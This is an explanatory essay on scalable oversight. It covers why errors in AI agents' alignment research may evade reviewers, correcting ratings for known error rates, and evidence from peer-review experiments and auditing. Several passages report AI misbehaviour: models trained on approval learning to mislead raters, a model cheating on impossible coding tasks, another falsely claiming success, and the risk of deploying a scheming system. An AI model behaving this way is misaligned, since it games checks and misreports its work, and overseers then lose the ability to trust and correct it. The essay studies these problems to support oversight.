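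Alignment research involves many judgement calls because researchers can't safely give a powerful AI system the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. An agent that learns to make these judgements from flawed human feedback will learn the flaws too.

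Human researchers also make errors that reviewers miss, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in research by AI agents could be harder to spot. The main one is optimisation pressure. As in the worked example above, training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make, so reviewers don't look for them. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. A reviewer can correct this in seconds, but only if they think to check the file names.

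Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are also likely to share mistakes, so agreement among several agents may be little stronger evidence than one agent's conclusion. The volume of AI research also leaves reviewers less time for each result, which may push them towards AI help and the risk of deferring to it, and makes connections between results harder to trace. Some solutions for very advanced systems may rest on concepts that people cannot follow, so more time and care would not reveal an error.

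The paper defends these five reasons but does not test them. Optimisation pressure is the best supported. It follows from how the training works, and Wen and colleagues observed something like it, though only under artificial conditions. The prospect of arguments no person can follow is more speculative because it concerns systems well beyond human ability.

### Combining evidence that shares a weakness

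An overall assessment could be wrong even if every study behind it is sound. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a new agent is safe rather than scheming, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the agent is safe as if it is scheming. If the results are independent, each one doubles the odds, which reach 1,024 to 1, a 99.9 per cent probability that the agent is safe. But if all ten depend so closely on the same theory of how AI agents behave that one favourable result guarantees the other nine, they count as one result. The odds are then 2 to 1, a probability of 67 per cent.

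The error in this example arises when somebody combines the papers, none of which contains a mistake that a referee could mark. Bowkis and colleagues trace connections between papers to the agents, to the reviewers' shared biases and to the methods and assumptions of the research itself. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others may be unknown, and a group of papers can be connected even when no two of them are. Relying on a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but if an agent selects them, people have to trust its selection.

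This is also a problem for proposals to split a hard judgement into easier parts. In a debate between AI systems, a judge can reject a claim by finding one bad step, but in a safety assessment each part yields a probability, and somebody still has to decide how the parts depend on each other. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, is among those who now say that existing versions don't solve this.

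### How the argument stands up to replies

One reply is that people already catch many of the errors AI systems make, and Bowkis and colleagues agree that many are relatively easy to catch. They cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of its attempts. But these tests work because the evaluators already know the task is impossible, so any claim of success must be false. When evaluators don't know the answer, they can't work out from the errors they catch how many they have missed. The errors caught so far are good evidence that current models make plenty of crude errors, but they don't show that subtle ones are rare.

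A better reply is that later scientific work often corrects what reviewers miss. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects errors well in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. But they argue that correction may come too late in alignment, because if an assessment is too optimistic, developers may deploy a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic.

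That answer is strong for a decision that nobody can reverse. It does not apply to most work that raters judge, such as a program that will crash in use if it is faulty. It is also weaker for the earlier stages of alignment research, where developers can try a method on a less capable model, see it fail and revise it. The authors accept that such tests are informative for models weaker than people, but doubt that methods that pass them will keep working beyond that level. The disagreement depends largely on whether a dangerous flaw would first appear in a weaker system, where it could do little harm.

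Developers can also train models on something other than approval. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true correctness, the models gave more correct answers and misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This largely answers the objection for tasks with clear right answers, provided that the check is thorough. But in their programming experiment, the reward came from two easy tests rather than human approval, and the trained model still produced faulty programs that fooled people.

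For fuzzy tasks, a developer might train a model on a related task with checkable answers and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, so that it becomes good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn to predict bad tests. Somebody also has to judge the new experiments to find out whether the skill has carried over, which was the original difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues don't think models' success at writing refutes this, because people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on their judgments.

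The paper proposes studying the problem in settings where the right answers are available, such as sandwiching, where experts supply them. It also suggests a contest in which one team uses an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The organisers would know where the errors were, so they could count how many the second team missed.

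## The view that fallible raters can be used if their errors are measured

An organiser can hide errors in a batch of work and count how many the raters miss. With that count and the share of sound work that the raters wrongly flag, the organiser can use their verdicts to estimate the true share of flawed work. This works even for mistakes that all the raters share, which averaging can't remove.

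### When experience makes people good judges

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) tried to work out why only some jobs teach people to judge well. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which people's intuitions went wrong, while Gary Klein had studied professionals such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often excellent. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

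Both regard skilled intuition as recognition, in which something in the situation matches a pattern in the expert's memory. They think it deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that what the expert can observe is a valid guide to the truth, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and unequivocal feedback, to learn these regularities.

Neonatal nurses in one study could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. They could learn to do this because infections produce early signs and the nurses soon found out whether they had been right. Stock pickers have no such signs to learn from, since any public information that predicted a share's price would already have moved it. Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who had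 hunches about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. His hunches came true because he was spreading the disease with his unwashed hands.

Few kinds of rating meet both conditions. A rater who judges short programs and then sees them run comes close. A referee may wait years to learn whether a paper's result holds up, and in the meantime hears only what the editor and other referees thought. A contractor who rates a cardiology answer may never learn whether the dose it recommended was right. Kahneman and Klein cite a list of professions with poor judgement that includes college admissions officers, who never see how the applicants they rejected would have done.

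Auditors appear both on that list and on its counterpart, a list of professions with real expertise. They may be good at judging hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein believe most professionals are uneven in this way, so an organiser can't rely on a rater's job title and needs to know how well the rater does each task.

Raters' confidence is a poor substitute for measuring their errors. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no validity, but he continued to feel sure of his predictions.

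Unreliable judges can hold useful knowledge. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a formula to each clinician's judgements and tested it on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights to the evidence every time.

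### Correcting a total for known errors

Suppose a share F of some work is flawed, and write Se for a rater's sensitivity and Sp for the specificity. The rater flags Se of the flawed work and 1 − Sp of the sound work, so the share flagged is

flagged = Se × F + (1 − Sp) × (1 − F)

Solving for F gives

F = (flagged + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The divisor shows whether the rater's verdicts contain any information. If Se + Sp is greater than 1, then Se is greater than 1 − Sp, so the rater is more likely to flag a flawed answer than a sound one, and a flag raises the probability that an answer is flawed. If the sum is exactly 1, the rater is equally likely to flag either, as someone flagging answers at random would be. The divisor is then zero and the formula is undefined.

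The rater of heart-disease answers described earlier had a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9, and flagged 20 answers out of 100. The formula gives (0.2 + 0.9 − 1) / 0.5 = 0.2, so an estimated 20 per cent of the answers were flawed. The raw figure was already right because the rater happened to miss 8 flawed answers and wrongly flag 8 sound ones. If the same rater flagged 30 per cent of another batch, the corrected figure would be 40 per cent.

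A weaker rater might have a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.75. The sum is 1.05, so the verdicts are slightly better than chance, but the divisor is only 0.05. If 20 per cent of answers are flawed, this rater flags 26 per cent on average, from which the formula correctly recovers 20 per cent. But if the rater flags 28 per cent, the estimate rises to 60 per cent, and if the rater flags 20 per cent, the estimate is minus 100 per cent, which is impossible. Dividing by 0.05 multiplies any sampling error by 20, compared with 2 for a divisor of 0.5.

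With 1,000 answers, the corrected share would typically be off by about 2.5 percentage points for the stronger rater and 28 for the weaker one. The weaker rater would have to judge about 120,000 answers to match the stronger rater's precision, so a rater who is barely better than chance is nearly useless in practice, even though their judgments contain some information.

These figures assume that the organiser knows the error rates exactly. In practice the organiser has to estimate them from work with known answers, which adds uncertainty. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, to a survey in East Africa. A rapid HIV test was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3 per cent. In an earlier study the test had a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of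 0.969, and correcting for these rates lowers the estimate to 2.4 per cent. But the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is 3.7 percentage points, more than the estimate itself. Most of it arises because the earlier study included only 32 uninfected people. When flaws are rare, a small uncertainty in the false-alarm rate can make the corrected estimate very imprecise, even if the test is good.

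*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same correction to AI models that act as judges. In one of its examples, the judge accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 30 per cent of incorrect ones. A model that is right half the time would score 60 per cent, and one that is right 90 per cent of the time would score 84, so a true gap of 40 points shrinks to 24 in the raw scores. Lee and colleagues estimate the judge's error rates by comparing its verdicts with those of people, which they treat as the truth. This is sensible for checking a cheap judge against a better one, but it doesn't help when the human verdicts are in doubt.

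Developers can build a similar correction into training so that, on average, a model learns from faulty labels as if they were correct. The formula has the same divisor. It also requires knowing the error rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in practice.

### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Organisers can sometimes avoid measuring error rates by asking raters an easier question. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgements to estimate an AI system's accuracy on multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different specialty. For each question, the organiser picks one option at random and asks the relevant specialist whether it is correct. The reply either identifies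 the right answer or rules out one option.

Suppose there are K options and the system's unknown accuracy is A. On questions where the specialist said "no", a right answer from the system can't be the excluded option. A wrong answer is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist has excluded one of these at random, so the two coincide with probability 1/(K − 1). The share of these questions on which the system avoids the excluded option, q, is therefore

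q = 1 − (1 − A) / (K − 1)

which rearranges to

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 0.9, the accuracy is 0.7. The specialists catch an error on 10 per cent of questions, but on average they should catch only a third of all errors, so the true error rate is 30 per cent. This is the earlier correction with a sensitivity of 1/(K − 1) and a specificity of 1. Nobody has to measure the sensitivity, because the random choice of specialist determines it.

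The estimate assumes that each wrong option is equally likely to be the one excluded. If specialists could choose which option to exclude, they might pick the most obviously wrong one. A capable system would rarely choose that option, so it would look more accurate than it is. The estimate also assumes that the specialists are right. With four options, each time a specialist wrongly excludes a correct answer that the system gave, the estimate gains three errors.

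An exclusion also gives less information than an answer. With four options and an accuracy of 70 per cent, the organiser needs about 3.9 exclusions to match the precision of one known answer. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20 per cent, the organiser needs 71.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on benchmarks with known answers and generated the exclusions from those answers, so no specialists took part. On medical exam questions, estimates of a model's accuracy from 300 exclusions averaged 92.7 per cent over three runs, the same as its score against the full answer key. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark covering many subjects, the estimates averaged 77 per cent against a true score of 78, but they had a standard deviation of 12.5 points between runs. For a small set of Japanese financial reports that the model had to sort into 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8 per cent with a standard error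 of 16.5 points, which gives almost no information about the model's accuracy. Combining exclusions with some known answers gave steadier results.

The tests confirm the arithmetic, but they don't show how reliably real specialists can rule out their own field, for instance when heart disease causes unusual symptoms. The method also needs a list of options, and Yin and colleagues suggest reframing some open-ended problems to provide one. For example, when an online service fails, the engineers for each component could say whether the bug is in theirs.

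### Where the correction fails

A correct estimate of how many answers are flawed doesn't show which ones are. In the heart-disease example, the estimate of 20 flawed answers is correct, yet 8 of the 20 flagged answers are sound and 8 of the 80 that passed are flawed. The estimate is good enough for tracking a system's overall quality, which is how Google says it uses its ratings. But it doesn't help a patient who reads one of the eight flawed answers that passed, or a developer who has to decide whether to trust a single safety assessment.

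The correction also fails if the error rates change. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing infected hospital patients with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, its sensitivity and specificity are both 97 per cent. In the general population, which contains more borderline cases, they are 72 and 92 per cent. If a tenth of a doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78 per cent chance of infection using the first pair of figures and a 50 per cent chance using the second. Similarly, testing raters on blatant mistakes will make them look better at finding subtle ones than they are.

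Comparisons between AI models are especially easy to get wrong. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with a single set of error rates put it 33 points behind, because the judge was much worse at grading that model's answers. Using separate error rates for each model gave an estimated difference near zero, with an interval from about −64 to +53 points. The judges were AI models, but the same arithmetic applies to human raters.

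Training on raters' approval can change their error rates in the most harmful direction. In the earlier example of failed training, half of the model's answers were flawed both before and after training, but raters flagged 35 of 100 before and only 15 after. Correcting these counts with the old error rates gives the right figure of 50 per cent flawed before training, but a wrong figure of 10 per cent after it. The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that this can happen with real raters, although its training set-up was artificial.

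The obvious remedy is to measure the error rates again for each new model, which requires new reference answers every time. If experts have to supply these, a method called PPI++ uses them more cautiously. It starts from the share of correct answers in the experts' sample and adjusts it using the raters' verdicts on the remaining work, making a smaller adjustment when the raters are less accurate. In Fiedler's biology comparison, this method at least put the right model ahead, though by about 15 points instead of 4.8.

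A developer who knows why raters err may be able to learn even from a mistaken verdict. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, return to the experiment with the robotic hand. If the developer knows that a rater wrongly believed the hand was grasping an object, the rater's approval is evidence that grasping is good, and the developer can reward grasping instead of what the hand really did. But if raters believe in every video that the hand both grasps and lifts the object, the developer can't tell from their verdicts which of the two they value. The proposal is theoretical, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody can specify people's beliefs precisely. They suggest approximating those beliefs with AI models.

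### Four questions that divide the three views

The algebra is compatible with all three views, and nobody denies that some work is easy to check or that some raters are easy to fool. The views differ on four questions that evidence can help answer.

Raters' verdicts can be corrected for error only if the raters' sensitivity and specificity add up to well over 1. Whether they do depends on how far reliability and validity fall as work moves beyond the raters' expertise. If checking work is easier than doing it, raters somewhat less expert than the author should still catch most serious errors. But if raters reward what looks right, their verdicts may be no better than chance, or worse when the author has learned what convinces them.

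Managing fallible raters depends on whether tests can identify the trustworthy ones. Sceptics object that a rater may do well on questions with known answers and badly on work that nobody can check.

Panels and escalation should catch what one rater misses if raters make different mistakes and notice when a case is too hard for them. But if everyone finds the same false argument convincing, a panel will approve it and nobody will escalate it.

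Help from AI may inform raters or make them defer. Those who think checking is easier than doing expect AI systems to point out flaws that people can confirm, while those who think raters reward what looks right expect people to adopt the AI's answer without an independent reason to think it correct. Researchers have to look at what raters do when the AI is wrong to tell which is happening.

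## How well peer reviewers find errors and agree

Journals and conferences have run many experiments on their own referees. In some, editors inserted errors into papers and counted how many the referees reported. In others, two groups judged the same papers independently. Most of these referees worked in or near the field of the paper, so the results show how well people judge work within their expertise. They provide a baseline for measuring any further loss of reliability on unfamiliar work.

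### Errors planted in medical papers

The largest planted-error study took place at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues used three published reports of randomised controlled trials, which assign treatments by chance. They removed the authors' names and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each report. They chose trials about medical records and communication to suit reviewers from every branch of medicine.

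Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, later analysed which errors the 607 reviewers had noticed. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 per cent. Two researchers had separately counted the errors each reviewer found, and their counts agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.91), so careless marking can't explain the low scores. If anything, the later averages overstate how well the reviewers did, because those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it (2.11) than those who continued (2.67).

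Two smaller studies also found that reviewers often missed flaws. For *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), the *BMJ* sent 420 reviewers an accepted paper with eight weaknesses added. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports changed this number. *Annals of Emergency Medicine* tested 262 reviewers with an invented paper. According to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*, 68 per cent of the reviewers did not realise that the paper's results did not support its conclusions.

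Some errors were much easier to find than others. In all three *BMJ* papers, reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to groups. They were especially likely to miss errors about the study's context.

The number of errors reviewers find also depends on a paper's conclusion. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from an association of science editors, summarises an experiment with 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. Each received one of two versions of a trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked. Reviewers found more errors in the version with no effect, scored its methods lower and were less likely to recommend it for publication. This error is systematic, because reviewers tended to lean the same way.

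### What training changed

After the first *BMJ* paper, one group of reviewers attended a full-day workshop, another received a package to study at home, and a third had no training. Two to three months later, the second paper contained nine major errors, of which the workshop group found 2.96 on average, the home-study group 3.14 and the untrained group 2.13. By the third paper, the benefit of training had shrunk from about one extra error to roughly half an error and was no longer statistically significant. About four in five of the trained reviewers who gave an opinion had expected their reviews to improve.

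Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably had little or no effect on how complete the papers were. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials and found no effect of training on review quality, although the trials' results varied widely.

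Longer training might help more, but the evidence conflicts. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with extended training in epidemiology and statistics wrote better reviews. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, cites a 2007 study by Callaham and Tercier in which no type of formal training or experience predicted how well someone reviewed.

### Whether one fatal flaw is enough

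Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, used an earlier study by the journal to argue that peer review does not work. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who had been a reviewer in that study, objected in a letter to *Times Higher Education*. She had told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if they wanted more, but they never asked. A researcher counting errors would record that she missed at least five of the eight, yet her review gave the editors enough to reject the paper. Greenhalgh argued that reviewing is a matter of interpretation and judgement, and that the *BMJ* had treated it as a technical search for errors.

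Schroter and colleagues concede that some reviewers may also have stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject a paper. The researchers thought all three papers should be rejected, and reviewers did much better at recommending rejection than at finding errors. On the first paper, 70 per cent of those who stayed in the study recommended rejection, as did 58 per cent of those who later dropped out. On the second, the figures were 76 per cent for untrained reviewers, 84 per cent after the workshop and 92 per cent after home study.

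Greenhalgh's defence, that reviewers stop at the first serious flaw, is convincing for those who rejected the papers, but it doesn't apply to the others. A reviewer who recommends publication has no reason to stop there. Yet fewer than 40 per cent of the reviewers who did not reject the papers noticed the biased randomisation, and they found fewer errors than the reviewers who did.

The high rejection rates are also hard to interpret because the study included no sound papers, so we can't calculate the reviewers' specificity, the share of sound papers they would have accepted. Training may have made reviewers harsher as well as more observant.

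An editor can reject a paper for one fatal flaw, but an author who wants to repair it needs to know about the other errors too. Even a correct rejection leaves the author unaware of any errors the reviewers didn't list, and the paper may well go to another journal. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, searched for the 1,264 papers that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS did not accept in 2014 and found that at least 427 had appeared elsewhere.

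### Two committees and the same papers

Researchers who plant errors in a paper must decide in advance what counts as an error. They have no comparable standard for a paper's overall merit, so conferences have tested whether reviewers agree about it.

In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the NeurIPS programme chairs, had two committees independently judge a random tenth of the submissions, with at least three reviewers per paper on each committee. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021, when submissions had grown more than fivefold, and reported it in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

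| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Both rejected, or authors withdrew | 101 | 580 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Agreement | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 61.3% | 64.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.34 |

In 2014 one committee accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44. If they had chosen at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 61.3 per cent of the papers, with both accepting about 11 and both rejecting about 90. They actually agreed on 123 papers, or 74.1 per cent, which gives a kappa of 0.33 (0.128 divided by 0.387).

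The 2021 agreement rate matches the 77 per cent that Leike cites. With the committees' actual acceptance rates, kappa is 0.34, slightly lower than the earlier estimate of 0.39, which assumed that each committee accepted a quarter of papers. Even 0.34 is a little too high, because it counts the 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing their first reviews as agreements. Without those papers, kappa is 0.31.

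The committees agreed mostly on which papers to reject. In both years, when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it about half the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time if they had chosen at random. They agreed even less about which papers were best. In 2021, one committee recommended 29 of the papers for talks or other special attention and the other recommended 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

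Some papers could reasonably go either way, so a split decision doesn't always mean that somebody made a mistake. In 2021 the committees could mark a decision as borderline, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the share of split decisions from 23 to 16 per cent. The organisers also showed committee members the other committee's reviews and asked for their opinion. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, reports that members called the paper borderline in 48 per cent of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45 per cent, and thought the other committee had been right in 7 per cent.

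In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. With only one committee, these problems might have gone unnoticed. The two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each was unanimous.

### How much of a score is one person's opinion

Cortes and Lawrence used about 6,000 scores from 2014 to estimate where disagreement comes from. They treat each score as the sum of three parts:

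score = shared view of the paper + reviewer's general generosity + reviewer's own view of this paper

Cortes and Lawrence estimated that judgments shared by reviewers contributed 1.28 to the variance in scores, differences in reviewers' generosity contributed 0.24, and opinions that other reviewers don't share contributed 1.27. The conference could correct for generosity because each reviewer scored several papers. Unshared opinions make up about half of the remaining variance of 2.55. Cortes and Lawrence call this half subjective, but it isn't all error, since two reviewers may both understand a paper perfectly and disagree about how original it is. It also includes any flaw that only one reviewer noticed.

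Averaging should reduce this part of the score. Under the model, the corrected scores of two individual reviewers would correlate at 0.50, and the averages of two groups of three independent reviewers at 0.75. The actual correlation between the committees' averages was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence consider this consistent with the model because they compare it with 0.50, the figure for individual reviewers. The correlation may have fallen short of 0.75 because reviewers on the same committee discuss papers and influence each other. They would then agree more with each other than with the other committee, and the model would wrongly count some of that agreement as a shared view of the paper's quality.

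Cortes and Lawrence had no reference answers to show whether the committees had chosen the right papers, so they looked at how often the papers had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak but significant (0.22). They conclude that reviewers were better at identifying poor papers than good ones. This is plausible, but citations are a rough measure of quality. The accepted papers had also mostly scored well, and a narrow range of scores tends to hide any correlation.

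Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence correlated with citations (0.25) more strongly than their quality scores did. The two separate committees also tended to be confident about the same papers (correlation 0.39). Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing both makes reviewers more confident and attracts citations. If they are right, a reviewer's confidence partly reflects how well the paper reads, which makes it a weaker guide to whether the reviewer has the expertise to judge the paper. Reviewers could also rate themselves "fairly confident" when "mathematics and other details were not carefully checked".

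### Judging proposals from further away

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) tested what happens when reviewers know less about the subject in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They ran part of a grant competition at an American medical school for research on a hormone-related disease. The 142 evaluators were researchers at the school, some from the field and some from outside it. Each scored 15 randomly chosen proposals out of 150, without knowing who had written them.

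Boudreau and colleagues measured the distance between each proposal and each evaluator's own research. A librarian labelled the proposals with terms from a standard medical vocabulary, and the team compared these labels with the ones on the evaluator's publications. They treated the distance as greater when the labels overlapped less.

On a 10-point scale, evaluators whose expertise was furthest from the proposals gave scores about one point higher than those whose expertise was closest. Proposals were assigned at random, so differences in their quality can't explain the gap. The distant evaluators' scores were also no more scattered than the close evaluators' scores, which suggests that less expertise raised scores rather than just adding random error.

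Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more of a proposal's problems. The choice of evaluators also made a large difference to the rankings. Proposals moved by about 32 places on average when they were ranked by the score of the evaluator with the closest expertise instead of the average score of all 15 evaluators.

The study can't show which scores were right, because nobody knew the proposals' true quality. Specialists might have been too harsh, for instance because they saw the applicants as rivals. Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of this, such as an unusually strong reaction to the closest proposals, and found none. Even the most distant evaluators were leading medical researchers, and nobody knows whether the trend would continue for people with no medical training.

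However close their own expertise was to the subject, evaluators also gave lower scores to the most novel proposals, those that combined topics in ways earlier publications had not. These proposals may have been worse, and researchers can't rule that out because they can't assign novelty at random. But if they weren't worse, the low scores show a bias that choosing evaluators closer to the subject would not have corrected.

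Danielle Li's study of grant committees at the US National Institutes of Health used a rough measure of quality based on citations. According to Boudreau and colleagues, the committees were more likely to fund proposals that cited their own members' work, but their decisions on those proposals also followed the quality measure more closely. Familiarity seems to have made committees both better informed and more favourable, so excluding everyone close to a proposal would remove knowledge along with bias.

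At the medical school, by contrast, reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The difference may be because the government committees knew who had written each proposal and discussed it openly, so they could favour people they knew as well as topics they understood.

### Novice reviewers

Reviewers can also lack expertise because they are early in their careers. For *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences*, Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues (2020) recruited students and recent graduates to review for ICML, another large machine-learning conference. As a trial, 134 of them each reviewed an unpublished paper. The organisers invited the 52 who wrote the best reviews to join the conference's 3,012 regular reviewers, and gave them a senior researcher to consult.

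Senior members of the conference rated the reviews on a scale from 1 to 3 without knowing which reviewers were novices. The novices' reviews averaged 2.26, compared with 2.08 for the regular reviewers. On a scale from 1 to 4, the novices rated their own expertise slightly lower than the regular reviewers did (2.83 against 2.98), but they were just as confident in their reviews (3.05 against 3.03).

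These novices had several advantages. They were the best of a larger group, reviewed an average of 3.0 papers each compared with 5.4 for regular reviewers, and received papers that matched their interests more closely. The ratings measured how good a review seemed to a senior colleague, not how many errors it caught, and the novices' reviews were about two-thirds longer. Still, only 12 per cent of those invited would have met the conference's usual requirements for volunteers. A publication record therefore seems a poor guide to who will write a good review, at least among people with some training in the field.

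### Checking what a report leaves out

Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, gave novices a much narrower task. They recruited 119 early-career researchers who had never reviewed a report of a randomised trial. After a short online course, each used COBPeer, an online checklist of what a trial report should contain, to check whether one manuscript included each detail.

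The tool covers nine areas. Eight concern missing information, such as how the trial assigned patients to groups or what harms occurred. The ninth is whether the authors switched the primary outcome, the main result they had said in advance they would measure. Pairs of experienced researchers who regularly assess trials to combine their results supplied the reference answers. Chauvin and colleagues then compared the novices with the journals' referees, using the reports those referees had already written on the same manuscripts.

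The novices classified 6.39 of the nine areas correctly on average, and the usual process 5.03. The difference was much larger for sensitivity.

| Flaw | Measure | Novices with COBPeer | Usual peer review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Missing information | Specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Switched primary outcome | Sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
| Switched primary outcome | Specificity | 77% | 98% |

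For missing information, the sensitivity and specificity of the usual review process summed to 0.97, compared with 1.47 for the novices. Flagging at random would give a sum of about 1, so a referee's complaint that information was missing gave the editor essentially no evidence that it really was.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the referees, who were not asked to go through the nine areas and whose silence counted as approval. They may have noticed a gap and thought it too minor to mention. The novices had a course, a list and instructions to use it, so the study can't show which of these helped most. The novices also raised more false alarms. The tool marked an area as incomplete if any listed detail was missing, whereas the experts counted only gaps that would seriously hinder someone using the trial's results.

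With the tool, a reader checks only whether the manuscript contains certain details and matches the trial's public registration. A report that describes a biased method of randomisation in full can pass. So can one that draws a conclusion its results don't support, the error that most of the reviewers at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* missed. Chauvin and colleagues propose that novices check the reporting first, so that senior referees can concentrate on questions that need their expertise. Their study did not test whether the senior referees would then find more of the deeper flaws.

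## How auditors judge work they could not do themselves

An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to influence investors. Many of the figures are estimates that require another profession's expertise. A petroleum engineer works out how much oil a field still holds, an actuary calculates what a company owes its future pensioners, and a valuer estimates what an acquired brand is worth. The auditor usually can't do any of this work. Unlike Gemini's raters, who may judge only the parts they understand, auditors must give an opinion on the accounts as a whole.

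Many of these estimates are fair values, the prices that assets would fetch in an orderly sale. Accounting rules sort them into three levels. A Level 1 value is the market price of an identical asset, Level 2 uses other observable data, such as prices of similar assets, and Level 3 depends on the company's own assumptions. One simple way to value a business is

value = next year's cash flow / (discount rate − growth rate)

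Suppose a business will earn $10 million next year and its earnings will grow by 3 per cent a year indefinitely. It is worth $167 million at a discount rate of 9 per cent and $143 million at 10 per cent. An auditor can check the arithmetic and compare the $10 million with the company's records and plans. But choosing between 9 and 10 per cent, which changes the valuation by $24 million, requires knowing what return investors demand for similar risks.

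### What the standards require

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies. An auditor may deal with a company's specialist, who helps prepare the accounts and whose work the auditor has to test, and with an auditor's specialist, who helps with the testing. The PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers auditor's specialists hired from outside the audit firm. An appendix to *AS 1201*, the standard on supervision, contains similar requirements for those the firm employs.

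Before using an outside specialist, the auditor must assess the person's competence from their professional certification, experience with this type of work and reputation. The auditor must also look for ties to the company that could bias the result and, if there are any, check the work more thoroughly or find someone else. The PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), a guide by its inspection staff, applies the same reasoning to companies' own specialists. It gives the example of an oil company's reserve engineer who reports to the chief financial officer and whose pay depends largely on the company's earnings. The auditor needs more persuasive evidence for this engineer's work, however experienced the engineer is, than for the work of an independent actuary at a respected firm.

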